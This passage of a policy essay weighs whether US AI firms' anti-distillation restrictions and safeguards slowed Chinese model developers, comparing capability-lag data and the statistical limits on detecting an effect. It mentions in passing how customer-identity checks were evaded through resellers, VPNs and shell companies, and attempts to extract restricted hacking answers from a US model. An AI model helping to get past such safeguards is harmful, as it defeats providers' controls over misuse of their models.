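Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The source who spoke about GLM-5.5 said that Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of 2026, but that the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A December release would come well before the deadline, so the forecast makes sense only if Z.ai needed additional chips or expected its suppliers to stop serving it early.

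Some suppliers may be leaving early. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching US customers to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip also fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. Falling Chinese demand would explain the drop, though a change of 7% could have many other causes.

The mid-2027 forecast for Moonshot's Kimi K4 is even more pessimistic. At the usual six-month interval, K4 would follow Kimi K3 in January 2027, again before the deadline. The forecast assumes a twelve-month interval, which Moonshot expects if it loses all its overseas computing. None of the six extra months comes from safeguards against distillation.

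The rule cannot have directly made GLM-5.5 miss its original schedule, because the model was already behind when the rule took effect. The company still had to finish training in late November, so it was not about to release the model that month. Anticipation of the rule is harder to exclude as a cause. Two people familiar with the process described the plan in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* before it was official. Data-centre operators could have begun turning down Chinese customers then, in which case a chip shortage may already have contributed to the delay, which Reuters' source partly blamed on safeguards.

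The two restrictions also worsen each other's effects, because chips and a teacher model can partly substitute for each other. If Z.ai lost some of both in the same autumn, the total delay could be longer than the sum of the delays each loss would cause alone, and there would be no correct way to divide that total between the two restrictions.

### Chinese releases in the same autumn

Other Chinese models came out in October and November, including an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on 17 October and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro the following week. On 28 October, The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter, that both companies had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, to train these models. Deccan Chronicle carried Reuters' summary of the report in *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026).

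OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. If the report is right, DeepSeek collected its answers, trained on them and released the result in less than seven weeks. Safeguards did not prevent this, although both companies were by then under public accusation. The speed also means that a newly effective safeguard could affect an upgrade within a couple of months. (A new flagship takes much longer to build, so the effect there might appear later.)

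This counts against the claim that safeguards had slowed Moonshot, but does not refute it. Moonshot could have collected its material in September and early October and lost access afterwards. It might also have still been able to get the answers, but more slowly and at greater expense. Neither account is detailed enough to tell. The October report has the advantage of citing several people, who were describing models that had already been released.

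Given the October report, it is unclear why Z.ai would have been stuck when DeepSeek and Moonshot were not. Z.ai may be worse at evading detection, or it may have depended more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's. The safeguards may also have been only a minor cause of its problems.

Z.ai did release a model, GLM-5.4, on Monday 23 November, the week of the Reuters report. It is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, but Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion, about the size of GLM-5.5. If the claim is true, customers already have much of what the late flagship was meant to offer, and Z.ai has a commercial reason not to rush a larger model that costs more to run.

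The claim is Z.ai's own, but the company has done well with models of moderate size before. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. Constantin calls GLM-5.4 a stopgap, which may also be fair, since a company whose flagship is late has good reason to release whatever it can in the meantime.

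Moonshot has so far kept to its schedule. Kimi K3 came out 5.6 months after Kimi K2.5, in line with the usual six months between major releases. Counting smaller releases, the intervals from Kimi K2 Thinking to K2.5, K2.6 and K3 were 82, 83 and 87 days. K3.1 Pro followed K3 after 95 to 101 days. That is the longest of the four intervals, but only by a week or two, which is well within chance variation. Kimi K4 was not due until January, so it was not yet late in November.

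### How much lag a late flagship adds

A late model lengthens China's capability lag only if it would have been the best Chinese model on its planned release date. GLM-5.5 might have been, given its size, but Z.ai did not have the top-scoring Chinese model on the ECI on any of the dates used to compare the restrictions. If GLM-5.5 would have scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, its absence does not affect the lag.

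Suppose instead that GLM-5.5 would have taken the lead among Chinese models, at a level that US models passed on 1 May 2026. If Z.ai had released it on 30 November, the lag that day would have been seven months. Releasing it on 31 December would make the lag eight months, and releasing it on 31 March 2027 would make it eleven. According to the source, safeguards account for part of the first extra month, and the computing rule would account for the other three.

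This would still be only one developer's lag. If DeepSeek or Alibaba released an equally good model in December, the national lag would be at most eight months, however long GLM-5.5 took. Z.ai may also use the extra time to improve GLM-5.5 enough to match a newer US model. If the model gained a month's worth of capability for each month of delay, its lag at release would be no longer than if it had been released on time.

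## What the cases share and whether the data could show an effect

A full year of ECI scores on each side of a restriction could reliably reveal a change in the capability lag only if the change were at least roughly two and a half to three and a half months. Most of the effects that the evidence makes plausible are about that size or smaller, so the scores can't show that the restrictions failed. Where the lag did grow, several other causes could explain it. Rules about who may buy access were widely circumvented, while the only reported delays followed safeguards that screen customers' requests and limit the responses.

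### The cases side by side

The table covers the four restrictions and the stronger safeguards of 2026. The lag column gives the lag in months at the start of the month in which the company acted and a year later, with the short count before the long count.

| Restriction | What it limited | What got through | Substitute at hand | Lag, before and a year later | Evidence that it lengthened the lag |
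|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's China block (July 2024) | API queries from China | VPN users, resellers, Azure's company customers | the same models on Azure | 4.0 to 3.0; 15.6 to 6.4 | almost none |
| Hidden reasoning (September 2024) | raw traces, for every customer | summaries, and some traces through extraction | Google's traces, then R1's | 6.1 to 4.5; 17.6 to 5.1 | most experiments produced weaker students, but no delay is known |
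| Organization verification (April 2025) | o3 and some features | large customers without ID | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | 3.4 to 4.4; 6.6 to 5.8 | weak, for about a month |
| Ownership rule (September 2025) | Chinese-controlled customers anywhere | about 190 million exchanges in 2026, by Anthropic's count | OpenAI's and Google's models | 4.5 to 5.9; 5.1 to 6.8 | weak, since slower US progress can explain the rise |
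| Stronger safeguards (2026) | suspicious accounts, risky answers, extractable traces | GPT-6 Astra's answers, reportedly | Google's and Meta's models | too early | one anonymous source for each of two companies |

The China block, the identity check and the ownership rule all depend on knowing who the customer is. A reseller or shell company can get past them by supplying an acceptable name, address or passport, and can then serve many customers. Safeguards that examine queries or weaken answers are harder for a reseller to evade, because it still has to send the question and can pass on only the answer it receives. Z.ai's failed attempt to collect hacking answers from Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example.

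Hiding the reasoning also limited what customers received, yet Chinese models caught up in the following year. Limiting output probably has little effect while another equally good source is available, as Google's and R1's reasoning traces were. Moonshot's switch to new teacher models, which Constantin reported, would be another example of this problem.

There are only five cases, and the contrast may partly reflect when reporters looked for delays. Reuters' sources described delays in November 2026. If a Chinese developer lost two months to OpenAI's block in 2024, the press may never have heard about it. Chip restrictions also make the effect of API restrictions hard to isolate. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and US AI companies clamping down at the same time, so a delay that autumn could come from either.

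Just Security argued that the companies' technical defences had proved insufficient and would not deter Chinese developers. That could be true even if the defences slow developers down, because a developer will keep trying as long as the answers it does get are worth the effort.

### The smallest change the scores could show

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for almost every ECI score. The intervals for o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in Epoch AI's frontier data extend 1.4 to 2.3 points either side on average, and Kimi K3's extends 2.5, so two points is a fair typical figure. A lag compares a Chinese score with a US one. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores is uncertain by

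$$\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\approx 2.8\text{ points}$$

At 14 points a year, 2.8 points equals 2.4 months. At the slower US pace over the year to September 2026, it equals 2.7 months. A single reading of the lag could therefore be off by two to three months in either direction.

Averaging several readings would help, but there aren't many. The best Chinese score rose eight times in the year from September 2025. Some of those releases came only weeks apart, and several came from the same developer, so they are worth perhaps four independent readings. The smallest change that a before-and-after comparison can reliably detect is about

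$$\Delta_{\min}\approx k\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of readings on each side, $s$ is their standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical reading falls from the average), and $k$ reflects how reliable the test has to be. To catch a real change 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no change, $k$ is about 3.35 for four readings on each side and 3.0 for eight.

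The errors in the scores imply an $s$ of about 1.5 months, but the actual scatter has at times been smaller. Chinese developers took between 3.0 and 5.3 months to match the four US leaders from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a standard deviation of 1.0 months. The scatter can be smaller than the score errors imply because an error that two models share, for instance from a faulty benchmark, cancels out when they are compared. Adding GPT-4, which took 14.8 months to match, and Claude 3 Opus, which took 6.7, raises the standard deviation to 4.3 months.

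| Readings on each side | Smallest detectable change if $s$ = 1.0 | if $s$ = 1.5 | if $s$ = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 months | 3.6 months | 10.2 months |
| 8 | 1.5 months | 2.3 months | 6.5 months |

With four readings on each side, the smallest change in the lag that the data could show is between 2.4 and 3.6 months. If the lag still varied as much as it did in 2023 and 2024, that minimum would be ten months.

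Most of the plausible effects are too small for the data to show. OpenAI's identity check might explain one month of the time a Chinese model took to match o3. Safeguards delayed GLM-5.5 by at most two months, according to the source's dates. If a quarter of Chinese progress depends on US outputs, losing all of them would add 2.7 months to the lag after a year, which is about the smallest effect the data could show.

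One change is about as large as this test needs, but it mostly disappears if the waits are sorted by when they began instead of when they ended. The four waits that ended before Anthropic's ownership rule averaged 4.1 months, and the five that ended after it averaged 6.8. The seven that began before the rule averaged 5.5 months, and the two that began after it averaged 5.9. Both ways of sorting are reasonable, but sorting by end date tends to put long waits in the later group. For example, OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and if a Chinese developer had matched it in four months, that wait would have counted as "before".

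Lags also change a lot between companies that no regional block separates. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* charts OpenAI's lead over Anthropic model by model. On Epoch AI's early-2026 scores and the one-point rule, Anthropic was level with OpenAI when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 3.6 months behind with Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and level again with Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Chip export controls and bans on Chinese customers did not cause these changes, which are as large as any effect the ownership rule might have had.

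### What else could have moved the lag

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, before any of the four API restrictions. Chip controls can therefore explain why there is a lag more easily than why it changed in a particular month. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats computing power as the main factor in who can compete at the frontier, and tentatively suggests that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the computing gap has. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

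Some of that computing gap reflects lower spending. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Four US companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, about nine times as much per company per year. Chan concluded that chip controls had slowed Chinese AI development in the near term, and told Scientific American that Chinese labs "talk about it all the time" (*China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

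Chip controls could also handicap Chinese developers more over time, even without new rules. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, with higher energy use and harder engineering. As US companies build larger clusters, Chinese developers need more chips to keep up. The lag would then lengthen gradually, and could easily have done so during the year after the ownership rule. The November 2026 rule on overseas computing suddenly tightens the controls, so a longer lag in 2027 would be even harder to attribute to safeguards against distillation.

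Withheld US models mostly make the lag look too short. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161 and notes that Anthropic's staff had a version by 24 February. If that version was equally strong, the best US model on 1 March was almost 13 points ahead of the best Chinese one, compared with 8 points based on published scores.

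That would not change any of the backward-looking lags in the table, because no Chinese model had come near 161. When one does, measuring the lag from the announcement of Mythos Preview instead of the release of GPT-5.5 Pro will make it about two weeks longer, and measuring it from the first use of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic will make it about two months longer.

scaling01 also suspected that Kimi K3 appeared to have caught up in July because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models. The autumn's releases support this as far as the score gap is concerned. Claude Fable 5.2 alone was 16.7 points ahead of Kimi K3.

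Withholding a model also prevents distillers from using it, and the US government was partly responsible for models being withheld. Fortune (2026) reports that the government temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to selected partners. Any effect of these measures on Chinese models in the second half of 2026 would be easy to mistake for an effect of the companies' own rules.

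Changes in the pace of US progress are the best-supported rival explanation, since they account for nearly all of the wider score gap in late 2024 and can account for the longer lag in September 2026. The 2024 speed-up also appears outside the ECI. Epoch AI points to a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

Benchmark scores may also misstate what a restriction does. If distillation raises test scores more than real ability, ending it would lower the scores more than the ability, and the ECI would exaggerate the damage. DeepSeek's small models distilled from R1 show how uneven the gains can be, and how a single benchmark can overstate how much a model has learned. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 97.3%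 for R1. On GPQA, a science test where guessing would get about 25%, it scored 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1.

It is less clear whether this applies to Chinese flagships. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer consistently was, and gave the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. In the July newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 somewhat brittle despite its exceptionally strong scores. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a Moonshot competitor, but the model's uneven results on other tests fit his observation.

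### How much distillation matters

A US official familiar with the July talks in Chengdu, where US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators, told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, AsiaOne reports. Each side had a reason to favour its own explanation, since the US was pressing China to act against distillation and people close to Chinese developers would want their engineers to get the credit.

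Specialists outside the dispute lean towards the second view. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, thought distillation was unlikely to be the primary factor. Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil US models, but said public information does not show how much this contributes. Chan likewise thinks distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, and also lists efficient model design, smuggled chips and rented overseas computing.

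CNAS (2026), by contrast, argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains each time they distil a new generation of US models, just as AI may be about to speed up its own development. If so, the effect of distillation could build up over time, and its share of one year's progress would understate its importance. CNAS gives the example of MiniMax, which says its M2.7 model helped in its own training.

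*Keeping up with the GPTs* comes closest to quantifying distillation's contribution. It guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to broad frontier ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of how the Allen Institute trained it, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. Another is OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks.

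This estimate leaves room for both sides. Models tend to improve by a similar amount each time computing power doubles, so it makes sense to compare savings on a logarithmic scale. For a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power, a saving of a factor $g$ makes up a share

$$\frac{\log g}{\log 10}$$

of the handicap. That is 48% for a threefold saving and 70% for a fivefold one. Distillation could then be the largest single help to Chinese developers and still leave a third to a half of the handicap for engineering, better data and extra chips to make up. The estimate is very rough, because the examples measure different things (tokens in one case, model size in the other) and neither involves a Chinese flagship.

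The two sides may also be answering different questions. The official was explaining why the gap narrowed, which depends on what changed, while the people close to Chinese developers were describing what goes into a good model. Chinese engineers could be responsible for most of a model's ability even if a sudden increase in distillation explained most of the catching up. Testing this would require knowing how much Chinese developers distilled in each year since 2023, but US companies have published only scattered counts from 2026.

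scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation from the speed of progress alone. On the Artificial Analysis index, leading Chinese developers have improved faster than US ones since some time between August and October 2025, even though the Americans had more chips and better models. That is also when Anthropic adopted its ownership rule, so on this index Chinese progress sped up just as access was supposed to shrink. The ECI points the other way, since Chinese models gained fewer points in the half-year after the rule than in the half-year before.

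scaling01 doesn't consider the method a good one. Catching up may simply be easier than leading, the index rewards skills that developers can readily train for, and the comparison picks out the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

### Studies that could settle it

Researchers could compare Chinese developers that relied heavily on the outputs of US models with those that did not. If the heavy users' lag grew by three months after a restriction and the other developers' lag grew by two, the restriction probably added one month to the heavy users' lag. Chip shortages and faster US progress would affect both groups, so their effects should largely cancel out. ByteDance, which reportedly banned distillation of rival models in 2023, is an obvious choice for the comparison group.

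This design needs even more data, because subtracting one change from another increases the uncertainty by a factor of about 1.4. With four readings per group on each side, the smallest detectable effect rises to between 3.4 and 5 months. Moonshot releases a major model only about twice a year, so four readings would take about two years on each side. ByteDance might also have learned indirectly from US models through Chinese open-weight ones, which would make the restriction look less harmful than it was. No published study appears to have compared developers in this way.

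Comparing skills within a single model avoids some of these problems. US companies block many hacking requests but answer most questions about ordinary programming. If distillation matters, a model trained on US models' outputs should be much further behind in hacking than in programming. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench while the leading US models averaged 76%. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards for the test, so it measured skills that customers could hardly have copied through an API.

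Mathematics does not fit this explanation. US models answer mathematics questions freely, yet Kimi K3 was also at least seven months behind on FrontierMath. Hidden reasoning might be part of the reason, since a model learns little from a short answer to a very hard problem. The cyber result also has other possible causes. US models had just made an unusually large jump in hacking ability, and Moonshot may have made little effort to train for it. UK AISI and CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so that score is less certain than the other models' scores.

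A better version would follow the same skill over time. If the hacking answers that Z.ai failed to get from Fable 5 matter, its models' hacking skills should have improved less relative to their programming skills from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 than they did between the previous pair of releases. The tests would have to be private so that Z.ai couldn't train for them. Even then, Z.ai's use of Claude Opus 4.6 and another US model as substitutes would shrink the difference.

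The most convincing evidence would come from training several copies of the same model, each with the same total budget of chip time. One group would learn from a closed US model and another from the best open-weight model. A third would have no teacher and would spend the saved chip time on reinforcement learning. The difference in scores between the first two groups would measure what a developer loses by having to use an open-weight teacher. A loss of two ECI points would equal about two months of progress at the recent Chinese pace.

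No published experiment appears to have compared a closed teacher, a free one and no teacher under the same budget, though some have tested parts of this comparison. OpenAI, and separately Javaheri and colleagues, used matched students to test the value of full traces, but every student learned from a teacher whose reasoning its developer would normally hide. DeepSeek compared a student of R1 with a similar model trained only with reinforcement learning, but R1 is a free teacher.

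A small version of the test would be affordable, as the experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues showed. US companies' terms need not be an obstacle, since Toner notes that people largely accept distillation by academics as legitimate if the resulting model won't compete commercially. But a teacher model that helps a small model a great deal may add little to a flagship with trillions of parameters, and a test at that size would be extremely expensive.

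US companies could help more easily by publishing records they already have. Anthropic and OpenAI know when they closed groups of accounts and which developers they linked to those accounts. With that information, researchers could check whether a developer's next model came out later or was weaker than usual, and compare that developer with others that still had access at the time. The companies might be reluctant, because distillers could use the same records to learn how quickly they had been caught.
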